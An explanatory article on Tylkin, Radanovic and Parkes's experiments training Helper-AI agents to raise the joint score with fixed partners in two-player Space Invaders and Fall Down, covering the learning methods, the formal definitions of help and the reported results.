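# Learning to help a partner in two-player Atari games, and what happens when the partner is unhelpful

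## Two-player Atari games as a test of cooperation

Two-player Atari games are a small test bed for cooperation between artificial agents, and between agents and people. Tylkin, Radanovic and Parkes (2021) used them to study whether a program can learn to help a second player, and whether it still helps when the partner changes, in *Learning Robust Helpful Behaviors in Two-Player Cooperative Atari Environments*. Tylkin and Parkes worked at Harvard University, and Radanovic worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems.

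The main game was Space Invaders. Two ships move along the bottom of the screen, shoot at rows of aliens and dodge the bombs that the aliens drop. In the cooperative version, both players' points go into one total, the joint score. The partner, who controls the second ship, may be a beginner who keeps running into bombs. Or the partner may shoot well enough but stay pressed up against the first ship, or for a while do something that makes no sense. The first player cannot speak to the partner or replace it, and must move and fire its own ship so that the two of them together score as much as possible. Being good at the game is not enough to achieve this. When Tylkin and colleagues paired an expert agent with weaker ones, each pair scored less than two copies of the weaker agent did.

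### How the agents learn

The artificial players, called agents, learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, 2023) describes it as a repeating cycle. The agent receives an observation, here the picture on the game screen. Its policy, the rule that picks the next action from what the agent observes, outputs an action such as moving left or firing. The game then advances, and the agent receives a reward, which in Atari games is normally the points just scored. An episode is the full series of these cycles from the start of a game to its end.

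The policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies just below 1, so points that come soon count slightly more than points that come late.

With two players the cycle stays the same, except that the next screen depends on both players' actions. Saadat and Zhao (2024) point out in *Enhancing Two-Player Performance Through Single-Player Knowledge Transfer* that this causes trouble while the second player is still learning. Its behaviour keeps changing, so for the first player the game itself keeps changing, and an action that worked early in training may stop working later. Many researchers accept this and train by self-play, in which an agent plays with current or earlier copies of itself. Self-play can produce very skilled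 players, but they have trained only with partners that play as they do.

The other solution is to freeze the partner's policy, so that its network keeps acting but stops learning. The learning agent can then treat the partner as part of the game, much like the aliens, and the two-player problem becomes an ordinary single-player one. Tylkin and colleagues trained each helper this way, with one frozen partner.

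The learning algorithm was ACKTR (pronounced "actor"), which Wu, Mansimov and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation*, had introduced. ACKTR trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates, for any given screen, the discounted points that the actor can still expect to collect from there; call this estimate V. After the agent has played k more steps, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic had predicted:

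advantage = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(screen after k steps) − V(screen at the start)

A positive advantage means the action turned out better than expected, so the update makes that action more likely in similar situations, while a negative advantage makes it less likely. The critic's estimates also move towards the totals the agent actually obtained.

ACKTR differs from other actor-critic methods in how it chooses the direction and size of each update. A small change to a network's weights may alter its behaviour a great deal or hardly at all, so ACKTR measures a step by how far it shifts the probabilities of the actor's actions, and shrinks any step that would shift them by more than a set amount. OpenAI, whose released code Tylkin and colleagues used, explains that without such a limit the new policy might behave radically differently from the old one and performance might collapse.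 Measuring the shift exactly would require a matrix far too large to compute for a network with millions of weights, so ACKTR approximates that matrix, layer by layer, with products of much smaller ones. An update then takes only 10 to 25 percent more computation than a standard one.

Wu and colleagues report that the method averaged 19,723 points on single-player Space Invaders after 50 million steps of training, compared with 1,757 for an older actor-critic method and a human reference score of 1,652. These numbers come from two training runs. They show that playing Space Invaders alone was no longer a hard problem by 2017, but they don't directly measure performance in the two-player game, where the rules differ.

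### The Arcade Learning Environment and its two-player extension

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that connects learning agents to Atari games. It runs the original game programs in Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. According to its maintainer, the Farama Foundation, it automatically extracts the score and the end-of-game signal for more than 100 games. DeepMind (2020) dates its use as a benchmark to 2012 and describes a suite of 57 games on which researchers commonly measure progress. In those tests, one agent played alone.

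In *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, Black, Terry and Santos (2020) extended the environment to support several players. Their version takes a list of actions, one for each player, and returns a list of rewards, instead of a single action and a single reward. It covers 24 games from 18 cartridges, since some cartridges have several quite different modes. Most of the games are competitive. Black and colleagues class Space Invaders as "mixed" because the players gain by fighting the aliens together but can also profit from each other's misfortune. They list only one purely cooperative game, a mode of the maze game Entombed.

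Their baseline experiments suggest that agents trained by self-play can do badly with unfamiliar partners. Black and colleagues tested each trained agent beside a player that chose its actions at random. In Joust and Wizard of Wor, both mixed games, the trained agent did significantly worse than a random agent in the same position. This did not happen in Space Invaders. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned to concentrate on fighting each other, which made both of them cautious and left points uncollected. The result fits the view that a game which rewards harming the other player is a poor way to train cooperation.

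The two-player games still work in 2026. They run on the Farama Foundation's *Multi-Agent Arcade Learning Environment Python Interface*, an emulator that is a fork (a separately developed copy) of the single-player environment. A Python library, PettingZoo, gives the games a common interface. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), PettingZoo's latest maintenance releases, on 26 and 27 April 2026, added support for new versions of Python and dropped some other environments but kept the Atari games. The documentation lists all 24 games with their rules and options. Fall Down, the second game that Tylkin and colleagues used, is not among them.

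### Space Invaders and Fall Down, before and after the changes

The Farama Foundation's *Space Invaders* documentation gives the rules of the two-player game. Each player sees the whole 210-by-160-pixel screen and can take six actions, including moving left, moving right, firing and doing nothing. An alien is worth 5 to 30 points, depending on how high it started, and a ship that flies across the top of the screen is worth 100. The players share three lives, so the third hit ends the game for both, whichever ship takes it.

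When the aliens hit one player, the other receives a bonus of 200 points, as much as for shooting forty of the lowest-scoring aliens or nearly seven of the highest-scoring ones. According to the documentation, sabotaging the other player is therefore a possible strategy, although every hit also brings the end of the game closer.

Tylkin and colleagues had the players maximise their joint score and removed the bonus a player received when the other lost a life. Both changes were necessary. If they had pooled the points but kept the bonus, every hit on either ship would have added 200 points to the joint score, and the agents might have learned to let bombs hit them, for as much as 600 points a game. That would have been a large distortion, since two copies of a medium-skilled agent averaged 1,134 points in the modified version.

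Neither change affects the shared lives. A clumsy partner not only fails to score but also loses lives that the first player needs, and if it takes three hits in quick succession, the episode ends no matter how well the other player does. A helper can therefore raise the total either by shooting more aliens itself or by playing so that the partner lasts longer.

Fall Down is a much newer game. Aaron Curtis wrote it for the Atari 2600 and published it himself in 2005 (PrinceWatercress, 2026, *PrinceWatercress plays Fall Down*). Platforms with gaps in them scroll up the screen, and two players, one red and one blue, race to drop through each gap. The first player to fall past a platform scores one point, according to AtariAge's *Fall Down* listing. Players can gain some advantage by stopping to collect power-ups, but a player who lingers is carried to the top of the screen and dies, and the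 platforms slowly speed up. In the default mode the players bounce off each other, so one can get in the other's way.

According to MobyGames' *Fall Down* (2007) entry, a dead player reappears after several seconds if the other player is still alive, and the game ends only when both are dead. While the partner is dead, the survivor can collect platforms without competition. A partner's mistake therefore hurts the pair much less than in Space Invaders, provided that the other player stays alive until the partner returns.

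On a conference poster about the same experiments, Tylkin and colleagues write only that they modified the standard game "to incentivize cooperative play". If they pooled the scores, as they did in Space Invaders, the players have no reason to race each other for each gap, since a platform is worth the same to the pair whoever captures it. Their total then depends on how many platforms they get through before both are off the screen at once.

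### The tools for training and for play with people

Tylkin's Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), introduced the two pieces of software used in the experiments. One modifies the Arcade Learning Environment and OpenAI Gym, a standard interface between agents and games, so that two agents can play at once and a frozen policy can act alongside one that is still training. These changes complement the extension by Black and colleagues, which appeared at about the same time.

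The same software can also write to the emulator's memory. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, and particular bytes hold information such as each player's location, the score and the remaining lives. Overwriting the right byte can therefore move a ship. Tylkin and colleagues used this to give players random starting positions. *OCAtari* (2023) later offered the same technique as a way to create new situations within familiar games.

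Varied starts matter because the console is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same game. According to the Farama Foundation's *Atari* documentation, an agent can in theory memorise a sequence of button presses that scores well. The usual remedy is to make the game repeat the player's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the player has chosen. In research on help, an agent that had memorised a routine for one partner and one starting position would look helpful in the test it trained for, but would be of little use once the partner stood somewhere else.

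The second piece of software, the Javatari Learning Environment, lets a person at home play beside an artificial agent. It builds on Javatari, an Atari emulator that runs in a web browser. Tylkin and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ran their human experiments with ten people. In one set of games, they sometimes moved a participant's ship abruptly to another position and sometimes asked the participant to do something unexpected for a while. A new study might not need a second emulator, because the single-player Arcade Learning Environment has been able to run in a browser since version 0.12.0, released on 29 May 2026 according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026). However, the two-player games still depend on the separate fork.

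### What the games test and what they leave out

These games are good tests of fast joint action. In the usual set-up, an agent chooses an action every four frames, or about fifteen times a second, and both players act at once. The agent gets no description of its partner, so it has to learn about the other ship from the pixels. The joint score measures success without a judge, and a researcher can repeat a game a hundred times, changing only the partner. Earlier studies of cooperation in Atari games had mostly used Pong, whose single ball and two paddles give players fewer ways to help each other.

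However, these games lack much of what people ordinarily mean by cooperation. In *Cooperative AI*, a workshop held in the same period, Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) named the abilities that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and working out bargains and institutions. Space Invaders exercises only the first of these, and only in the narrow sense of responding well to another ship's movements. The players cannot talk, so a helper cannot ask what the partner intends or warn of a bomb. Each game also ends within one episode, so a partner cannot build a reputation, and a helper has no reason to accept a bad game now for a better relationship later.

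The modified games give both players the same reward, so neither has a private goal. The 200-point bonus in the original Space Invaders did create one, and Black and colleagues conclude that a robust agent in such mixed games has to cope with both aggressive and cooperative play from the other player. Tylkin and colleagues removed the bonus, which made the game a cleaner test of help but left an artificial partner trained on the joint score with no reason to do harm. Such a partner can still play badly or oddly. To study a selfish or hostile partner, a researcher has to restore the conflict, for instance by training the partner on a different reward.

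## Helpfulness as the best response to a particular partner

### A definition of help

People usually call a player helpful for meaning well, or for doing what others ask. Tylkin and colleagues needed a meaning that a learning algorithm could optimise, so they tied helpfulness to one particular partner. A Helper-AI is an agent that has learned the best response to that partner, which is the policy that earns the highest joint score when the two play together. Let J(h, p) be the expected joint score of a helper h and a partner p. The helper for p is then

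h*(p) = the policy h that maximises J(h, p)

To judge whether an agent helped, the researchers compared its score with self-pairing, in which the partner plays with a copy of itself. The help that h gives p is the difference:

help(h, p) = J(h, p) − J(p, p)

A perfect best response cannot give negative help, because the helper could always copy the partner. If an agent lowers the score, it is not a best response to that partner, either because its training ended too early or because it learned to do something else.

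Other researchers have chosen different baselines. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) measures a robot's assistance by the net change in reward for a person who is still learning which of several options is best. The nearest equivalent in Space Invaders would be to remove the first ship, but that would change the game itself. Using a copy of the partner as the baseline keeps two ships on the screen and adds no ability that the partner lacks, so any gain over that baseline must come from how the helper plays.

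### An example with two sides of a screen

An invented game illustrates the definition. Two players each choose one side of the screen to cover. Together they earn 10 points if they cover different sides and 4 if they cover the same side. A novice covers the left 80 percent of the time and the right 20 percent, whatever the other player does.

An expert has trained for a long time with another expert, and the two have settled into a habit: this one always takes the left and its companion always takes the right. Together they earn 10 every time, which is the most the game allows. With the novice, the expert's habit is a poor fit. The two collide on the left 80 percent of the time, so they earn

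0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2

Two novices choose independently. They land on the same side with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and they earn

0.68 × 4 + 0.32 × 10 = 5.92

A helper that always takes the right meets the novice's habit with its opposite:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

| Who plays with the novice | Chance of covering different sides | Expected joint score | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
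| Expert, always left | 20% | 5.2 | −0.72 |
| Another novice, left 80% of the time | 32% | 5.92 | 0 |
| Helper, always right | 80% | 8.8 | +2.88 |

Replacing one novice with an expert therefore lowers the score. The expert's better aim would make up for this only if it added more than 0.72 points, assuming it added the same amount on either side of the screen. Even then, a player with equally good aim who took the right side would earn 3.6 points more than the expert.

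The helper only needs to know whether the novice covers the left more than half the time, not the exact figure of 80 percent. If the novice covers the left with probability x, taking the right earns 4 + 6x and taking the left earns 10 − 6x, so the right is better whenever x is above one half. But no policy in this game helps every partner, and the one that helps the novice can do harm with someone else. With a player who covers the right 80 percent of the time, a helper that always takes the right earns 5.2, as little as the expert earned with the novice.

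Habits like the expert's can easily arise in the Atari experiments. Tylkin and colleagues trained their ordinary agents by letting one network control both ships, then extracted single-player policies from it at different points in training. Each agent had therefore learned alongside a partner whose habits developed together with its own.

### Help, skill and obedience

Help is easier to separate from skill in chess, because researchers can measure both in the same game. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired a strong program with a weak one to play one side. A coin toss before each move decided which of the two played it, and they could not consult. The weak partner was Maia, a program trained to imitate human players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The opposing team paired another Maia with Leela, a superhuman open-source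 program.

One of their agents, the expector, comes close to a best response in the sense defined above. It has models of the other players, simulates who might make the next two moves, and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. Its team took 66.5 percent of the points against Leela's team, though the expector took 14 percent against Leela in ordinary chess. Another agent, which searched ahead using only Maia's judgement, took less than 1 percent against Leela alone but about 60 percent in a second team format, where the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move.

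The agents' advantage disappeared when Hamade and colleagues put Maia itself in the strong player's seat, so the agents did not win simply because they were weaker and therefore more like their partner. The quality of individual moves gives a better explanation. In the coin-toss games, the expector's own moves lowered its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But the Maia on the expector's team lost only 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. The expector played slightly weaker moves to leave positions that its partner could handle, and it also lured the opposing Maia into mistakes. A purely cooperative game has no opponent to lure, so the chess results somewhat overstate how much of the gain came from helping the partner.

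Obeying a partner is also not always the best way to help them. Suppose the novice in the two-sides game tells the other player to take the left, but then mostly goes left too. An obedient player earns 5.2, while a helper that ignores the instruction earns 8.8. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on the person's underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows literal orders. The advantage shrinks when the robot is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational they are, so the paper suggests that robots should decide case by case but err on the side of obedience. This conflict does not arise in the Atari games because the partner cannot give orders.

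Researchers also study helpers that must first find out what their partner wants, using models called assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a model in which the human and the robot share a reward that depends on a parameter θ, which only the human observes. The robot watches the human act and updates its beliefs about θ. How much it can learn from an action depends on what the human would have done with other goals. In the version studied in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant's choice likewise depends on θ only through the human's action. An Atari helper doesn't have to infer the goal, because both players train on the score, but it does have to learn how its partner plays.

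### When the partner misunderstands the game

A partner may share the helper's goal and still play badly because it misunderstands how the game works. Parkes, Radanovic and Tylkin studied this case with the computer scientist Christos Dimitrakakis before they turned to Atari. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis et al., 2017) introduced the term Helper-AI for the better-informed player. Its motivating example is a car that a person and a program drive together, where the person overestimates rare dangers and takes the wheel when it would be better not to.

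A multi-view decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each of two players, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward ρ(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s, a discount factor γ, and two transition models, μ₁ and μ₂. Each model gives the probability of every possible next state, given the current state and both players' actions. The players receive the same rewards, but player i evaluates a pair of policies by its own model:

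uᵢ(π₁, π₂) = expected value of ρ(s₁) + γρ(s₂) + γ²ρ(s₃) + …, calculated with μᵢ

Player 1 is the helper, and its model μ₁ is correct. It moves first in the sense that it commits to a policy π₁ for the whole game. Player 2 sees this commitment and chooses the policy B(π₁) that looks best according to μ₂. What the helper really gets from committing to π₁ is therefore

V(π₁) = u₁(π₁, B(π₁))

Game theorists call this arrangement, in which a leader commits and a follower responds, a Stackelberg game. Few people work out a best response in their heads, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues present the best-response assumption as a model of how a person behaves after adapting to the helper for a while.

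Commitment matters even between players with a common reward, because once they disagree about what an action leads to, they rank the same plans differently. The helper then faces someone who in effect has other interests. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) gives a standard example of the value of commitment when players' interests differ. A player who would earn 1 when both sides move at once can earn 2 by committing to a move that would otherwise be a mistake, because the other side then changes its response. The player can earn 2.5 by committing to a coin toss between its two moves.

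Dimitrakakis and colleagues compare three plans. The best joint plan is the pair of policies that would earn the most if both players followed it. The informed plan is the commitment that maximises V, given what the partner really believes. The naive plan is the helper's half of the best joint plan, which the helper plays on the assumption that the partner's model is correct and that it will play the other half. Their Lemma 2 puts the three values in order:

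u₁(best joint plan) ≥ V(informed plan) ≥ V(naive plan)

The proof has two steps. First, the best joint plan is a maximum over all pairs of policies, including pairs that the partner would never agree to, so no plan can do better. Second, the informed plan is a maximum over everything the helper could commit to, including the naive plan, so it does at least as well as the naive plan.

All three values differ in a modified version of the two-sides game. The pair earns 12 if the helper covers the left and the partner the right, 10 if they do the reverse, and 4 if they share a side. The partner wrongly believes that there are so many bombs on the right that the pair will earn only 3 whenever the partner goes there. The best joint plan earns 12. A naive helper goes left and waits for the partner to cover the right, but the partner prefers an expected 4 to an expected 3 and goes left too, so they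 earn 4. An informed helper knows that the partner will not leave the left, so it takes the right and they earn 10. To get the last 2 points, it would have to correct the partner's belief, which in this model it can do only through its own play.

### How much a wrong assumption can cost

Lemma 2 gives the order but not the size of the gaps. For the naive plan, Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let d measure how far apart the two models are: for each state and pair of actions, add up the differences between the probabilities that the models give to each next state, and take the largest total. Then, in the published version,

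V(naive plan) ≥ u₁(best joint plan) − 2d / (1 − γ)²

If two models differ by at most d, the value of any fixed pair of policies differs between them by at most about d / (1 − γ)², since a small error at each step affects everything that follows. Under the partner's model, the partner's response is at least as good as the one the helper hoped for. Converting that comparison to the true model can add one such error for each of the two responses, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

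The guarantee is weak for most realistic disagreements. With γ = 0.95, the value used in the 2017 simulations, the total reward is at most 1 / (1 − γ) = 20, while the formula allows a loss of up to 800d. Once d reaches 0.025, the naive helper could therefore lose everything. A d of 0.025 means that, in the worst state, the models disagree about where 1.25 percent of the probability goes. Two of the three conference reviewers of *Multi-View Decision Processes* similarly complained that they could not tell how tight the bounds were or whether they established anything substantial.

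A refined version of the bound is more useful for thinking about help. It replaces the gap between the models with the gap between the partner's actions and those the helper expected, weighted by how strongly the partner's actions influence the game. A partner's beliefs can be very wrong without doing harm, provided that they never change its actions or that its actions hardly affect the game. The helper needs to predict the partner's behaviour, and the partner's beliefs matter only insofar as they help with that.

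The helper may not even need accurate predictions, though this seems to depend on the partner. *Multi-view Sequential Games*, an earlier working paper by Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017), found in experiments that a helper could be useful with inaccurate beliefs about the human's model. The evidence from *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* is more mixed. A robot that assumed the person was learning generally did better than one that assumed the person already chose almost optimally, even if it was wrong about how the person learned. But only a robot that modelled the learner correctly could successfully help one type of simulated learner, which mostly picks the option that looks best so far and occasionally picks at random.

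### Why planning for a responsive partner is hard

Finding the informed plan is NP-hard. If a method could always find it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, it could also be used to solve a large class of difficult problems efficiently, and nobody knows whether such a method exists. Letchford and colleagues had already shown that computing the best commitment in two-player games played over a series of states is NP-hard. Dimitrakakis and colleagues extend this result to the informed plan by showing that any such game, including one with conflicting interests, can be quickly rewritten as a multi-view decision process.

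For leaders whose policy depends only on the current state, Letchford and colleagues start from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be satisfied. They turn the formula into a game that begins at a randomly chosen clause. The leader earns a point only if her commitments for the variables, which come up later in the game, give the follower a reason to cooperate. She must use the same commitment for a variable in every clause that contains it, so she can average a full point only if the formula has a solution. A leader with unlimited memory could avoid this restriction by committing differently depending on the starting clause. For that case they use the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The items correspond to promises that benefit the leader at the follower's expense, and if the follower's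 total loss is too large, the follower refuses to enter the game.

In both constructions, a commitment in one state changes what the partner is willing to do in others, so the helper cannot work out its best action one state at a time. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also prove that there may be no single rule from states to actions that is best from every starting state. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the game. At each state, it considers every action the partner might take, calculates the best mixture of the helper's actions that would make the partner prefer that action, and keeps the best result. The algorithm is approximate and, as a reviewer objected, has no guarantee on how far its answer falls short. In simulations where a person could override the program but incurred a penalty for doing so, the informed helper did considerably better than the naive one.

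Freezing the partner removes this difficulty, because a frozen policy does not change in response to the helper's plan. The helper then faces a single-player problem, which a computer can solve exactly in polynomial time for small games and approximately with reinforcement learning for Atari games. Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper uses this case as a reference. It starts with the partner's response to the naive plan and calculates the gain Δ that the helper could make by best-responding to it if the partner's policy stayed fixed. The helper can gain all of Δ with a frozen partner, but with a responsive one it may have to settle for less, by mixing the new policy with the old one so that the partner has no reason to switch.

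Treating the partner as fixed limits what the Atari results can establish about people, because people adapt. A person who notices that the other ship always covers the right may stop going there, or may start to rely on that coverage. J(h, p) with a fixed p does not account for either change.

### Hard cases for the definition

The definition counts any gain in the total over self-pairing as help, even if the helper shoots every alien itself while its partner drifts about in a corner. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, studied this problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup for a shared reward. They counted how often one player's action set up an action by the other, such as putting down an onion that the other then picked up. The onion had to end up in a delivered soup, and merely passing it back and forth didn't count. They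 tested agents from four leading methods for cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

In the games with human partners, reward and cooperation had a correlation of 0.81 in a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, but 0.19 in one where a single cook could do everything. In the second kitchen, two kinds of agent each earned 120 points when paired with themselves, but one pair averaged 10.23 useful exchanges and the other 1.82. The human participants often tried to start an exchange there, and the agents failed to take up between 70 and 98 percent of these attempts, depending on the method.

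Space Invaders resembles the second kitchen, since either ship can clear the aliens without the other. A high joint score is therefore weak evidence of teamwork. Researchers could test for teamwork by also pairing the helper with a ship that does nothing. If the score stayed the same, the helper would only have replaced its partner. The Atari helper does appear to coordinate to some extent. Tylkin and colleagues observed that it played more in the centre of the screen and that fewer games ended through miscoordination. Replacement should count as help only if the partner wants the aliens gone and doesn't care about playing. Biswas and colleagues trained agents to cooperate more by adding a bonus for useful exchanges to the reward, and the agents earned about as much as before.

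Dependence is a more serious problem for the formula because it can increase the measured help. Suppose the novice in the original two-sides game gets used to the helper on the right and stops covering that side altogether. The pair now earns 10 in every round. Two such novices would always collide on the left and earn 4, so the measured help rises from 2.88 to 6. More than half of this increase comes from the lower baseline, so the formula rewards the helper for making its partner worse. According to Harvard's engineering school, research on decision-making has found that people who rely too much on AI recommendations can make worse choices and lose expertise over time.

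A simple way to fix the baseline is to keep using the score of two novices from before they met the helper. The measured help then rises only to 10 − 5.92 = 4.08. This still leaves out the harm to the novice's own ability, which a researcher could measure by removing the helper and having the novice play with someone else. Tylkin and colleagues did not need to do this for their artificial partners, whose policies could not change.

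A helper may also raise the score in a way that its partner dislikes. The novice might want to practise on the right, where every attempt earns 4 points instead of 10 if the helper is always there. If the lost practice matters more to the novice than the 2.88 points gained, the novice would be better off with a second novice, although the helper still counts as beneficial under the definition. Tylkin and colleagues gave some of the Atari partners preferences of this kind by changing their rewards during training, so that they preferred to stay close to the other ship or to keep away from it. The results for these agents are in game points, which don't measure whether the partner got the distance it had learned to prefer.

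Such preferences could be added to J, but the helper would then have to discover them, and the problem would become an assistance game. As long as the score represents everything the partner wants, the definition is exact and easy to test. With human partners, the definition measures help towards a high score, which may be only part of why they are playing.

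## What trained helpers achieved in Space Invaders and Fall Down

Reinforcement learning only approximates a best response, so researchers have to measure how much a trained helper adds. Tylkin and colleagues did this for five artificial partners in Space Invaders and also trained helpers for Fall Down. They presented the study at the *Cooperative AI* workshop in 2020. Their three-page 2021 paper gives the Space Invaders scores in full, but the Fall Down results and the analysis of how the helpers behaved are only summarized on a conference poster.

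### Training the partners and their helpers

Tylkin and colleagues first needed partners with different levels of skill. They trained one network to control both ships. It had two heads, or separate sets of outputs on top of shared layers. One head chose the first ship's actions and the other chose the second ship's. With six actions for each ship, two heads need twelve outputs, while a network that picked the two actions as a pair would need 36.

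The researchers copied this network at four points during training, kept the policy for a single ship from each copy, and froze it. S1, the novice, comes from early in training, S2 and S3 from later, and S4, the expert, from the point where the score had stopped improving. S1 plays badly because its training is unfinished, so its mistakes may not resemble a human beginner's.

Two more partners, trained with changed rewards, differ from S2 in style. S2-close tends to stay near the other ship, and S2-distant tends to keep away from it. Two copies of S2-close average 1,111 points and two copies of S2-distant average 1,141, both within about 2 percent of the 1,134 that two copies of S2 earn.

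To train a helper, the researchers gave one ship to a new agent while a frozen partner steered the other. ACKTR updated the helper's network using the points scored by either ship. The helper got no bonus for protecting its partner or leaving aliens to it, so if it learned to do these things, it was because they raised the total score.

For each of the five partners, Tylkin and colleagues trained a helper until it stopped improving. They also trained a Bounded-Helper-AI for S2, limiting it to the number of training episodes S2 had. In the tests, each pair played 100 games with both policies fixed, and the researchers averaged the joint scores.

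### Scores in Space Invaders

Every partner scored more with the helper trained for it than with a copy of itself, and every partner scored less with the expert.

| Partner | With a copy of itself | With the expert S4 | With its on-target helper | Change with S4 | Change with helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 878 | 694 | 1,701 | −21% | +94% |
| S2 | 1,134 | 963 | 2,434 | −15% | +115% |
| S2-close | 1,111 | 457 | 1,932 | −59% | +74% |
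| S2-distant | 1,141 | 711 | 2,375 | −38% | +108% |
| S3 | 2,141 | 1,826 | 3,844 | −15% | +80% |

The helpers raised the score by 94 percent on average, with gains ranging from 74 to 115 percent. The most skilled partner, S3, gained the most points, earning 1,703 more with its helper than two copies of S3 earned together. Its percentage gain is lower only because two S3 agents already score well.

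An agent paired with its helper also scored more than two agents from the next stage of training. S1 with its helper earned 1,701 points, while two S2 agents earned 1,134. S2 with its helper earned 2,434, while two S3 agents earned 2,141.

S2-close was the hardest partner to help. It gained 821 points, compared with 1,300 for S2, although the two do about equally well when paired with copies of themselves. This is probably because a ship that follows its companion leaves part of the screen uncovered wherever the companion goes. The helper can influence where the two ships are, but it can't easily spread them out. The expert did far worse than the helper with S2-close, and together they earned less than half of what two copies of S2-close did.

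Crowding can't explain all of the expert's trouble. S2-distant keeps its distance, which should leave each ship its own part of the screen, yet S2-distant and the expert earned only 711 points together, 252 fewer than S2 and the expert. With its own helper, S2-distant earned almost as much as S2 did with its helper.

With the bounded helper, S2 earned 2,148 points, 89 percent more than in self-pairing. That increase was 78 percent of the gain from the fully trained helper, so a helper learned most of what it could about playing with S2 early.

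### Results in Fall Down

For Fall Down, Tylkin and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison, pairing a partner with a copy of itself, a more skilled agent or its on-target helper, and averaging the scores over 100 games. According to the poster, an expert consistently lowers the score in both games, and an on-target helper clearly raises it.

This agreement is informative because a weak partner hurts the pair much less in Fall Down, where a dead player returns as long as the other survives. A skilled player should therefore help its partner simply by staying alive. If an expert lowers the score even here, the players are probably getting in each other's way, for example by knocking each other away from a gap. A helper may raise the score a good deal just by choosing a better moment to drop.

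A helper can do only so much by keeping out of its partner's way. An agent that could also override its partner's actions did much better than an ordinary helper, especially in Fall Down. Apparently, the partner made some serious mistakes that the helper could not prevent by moving its own player.

### How the helpers played

Tylkin and colleagues also examined why the Space Invaders games ended. A game ends when the players lose their third life or the aliens reach the ground, and either can result from poor coordination, for example when each ship leaves the same group of aliens to the other. The researchers kept S2 as the partner and varied the agent that controlled the first ship, running 100 games with each agent. With H(S2) controlling the first ship, the share of games that ended through miscoordination fell to 15 percent.

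If one cause of game endings becomes rarer, the others must make up a larger share. The fall in miscoordination is consistent with the helper keeping games going longer, but the percentages don't measure how long games lasted. With 100 games, the 15 percent figure has a margin of error of about 7 points.

The ships' positions are the second piece of evidence. The artificial agents started on the left, at position 35 on the horizontal scale, and human partners on the right, at 117. The helpers spent less time at their starting position and more time in the centre of the screen than other agents did.

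This differs from the division of labour in the two-sides game, where the helper takes one side and leaves the other to the novice. A ship in the centre can move quickly to either side, so the helper may have been shooting aliens that its partner missed. It may also have been shooting aliens that its partner would have hit anyway. The positions alone fit both explanations. To tell them apart, we would need to know which ship shot each alien and whether the other ship could have shot it.

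### The argument that the gain comes from helping

A higher score with a helper could have other causes than help. The helper might simply be a better player than a copy of its partner, or it might have trained for longer. Tylkin and colleagues use the expert and the bounded helper to rule these explanations out. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each partner scores more with the helper trained for it than with a copy of itself.
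2. If skill at the game explained this gain, an expert would raise the score as well.
3. The expert lowered the score with all five partners.
4. If longer training explained the gain, it would disappear once the helper trained no longer than its partner had.
5. With equal training, the helper still raised S2's score from 1,134 to 2,148.
6. Apart from skill and the amount of training, the helper differs from a copy of the partner in having learned beside that partner.
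7. The gain therefore comes from learning to play with that partner, which is what helping means in these experiments.

The measured results are clear enough, but the argument also relies on the doubtful assumptions that S4 is a fair test of skill, that equal numbers of episodes mean equal training, and that no other difference remains.

### Whether the expert was a fair test of skill

S4 learned together with one partner and may be an expert only with that partner. This is a common problem with self-play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe agents trained this way as overfitting to their training partners, meaning that they learn habits that work with those partners but fail with others. S4 had the most time to develop such habits. Its low scores may therefore reflect a poor fit with its new partners rather than show that skill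 is of little use.

The scores with S2-close support this suspicion. Neither ship can score less than zero, so S4 averaged at most 457 points beside S2-close. Two copies of S2-close averaged 1,111 together, or about 556 each. The supposed expert thus scored less than a medium-skilled agent did beside the same partner, and couldn't use much of what it had learned about shooting aliens and dodging bombs.

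In the same column of results, S4's pairings with S2, S2-close and S2-distant earned 963, 457 and 711 points. Those three partners do almost equally well in self-pairing, and S4 is the same agent each time, so neither player's general skill can explain differences this large. The fit between the two players' styles must matter a great deal, even if S4 doesn't deserve to be called an expert.

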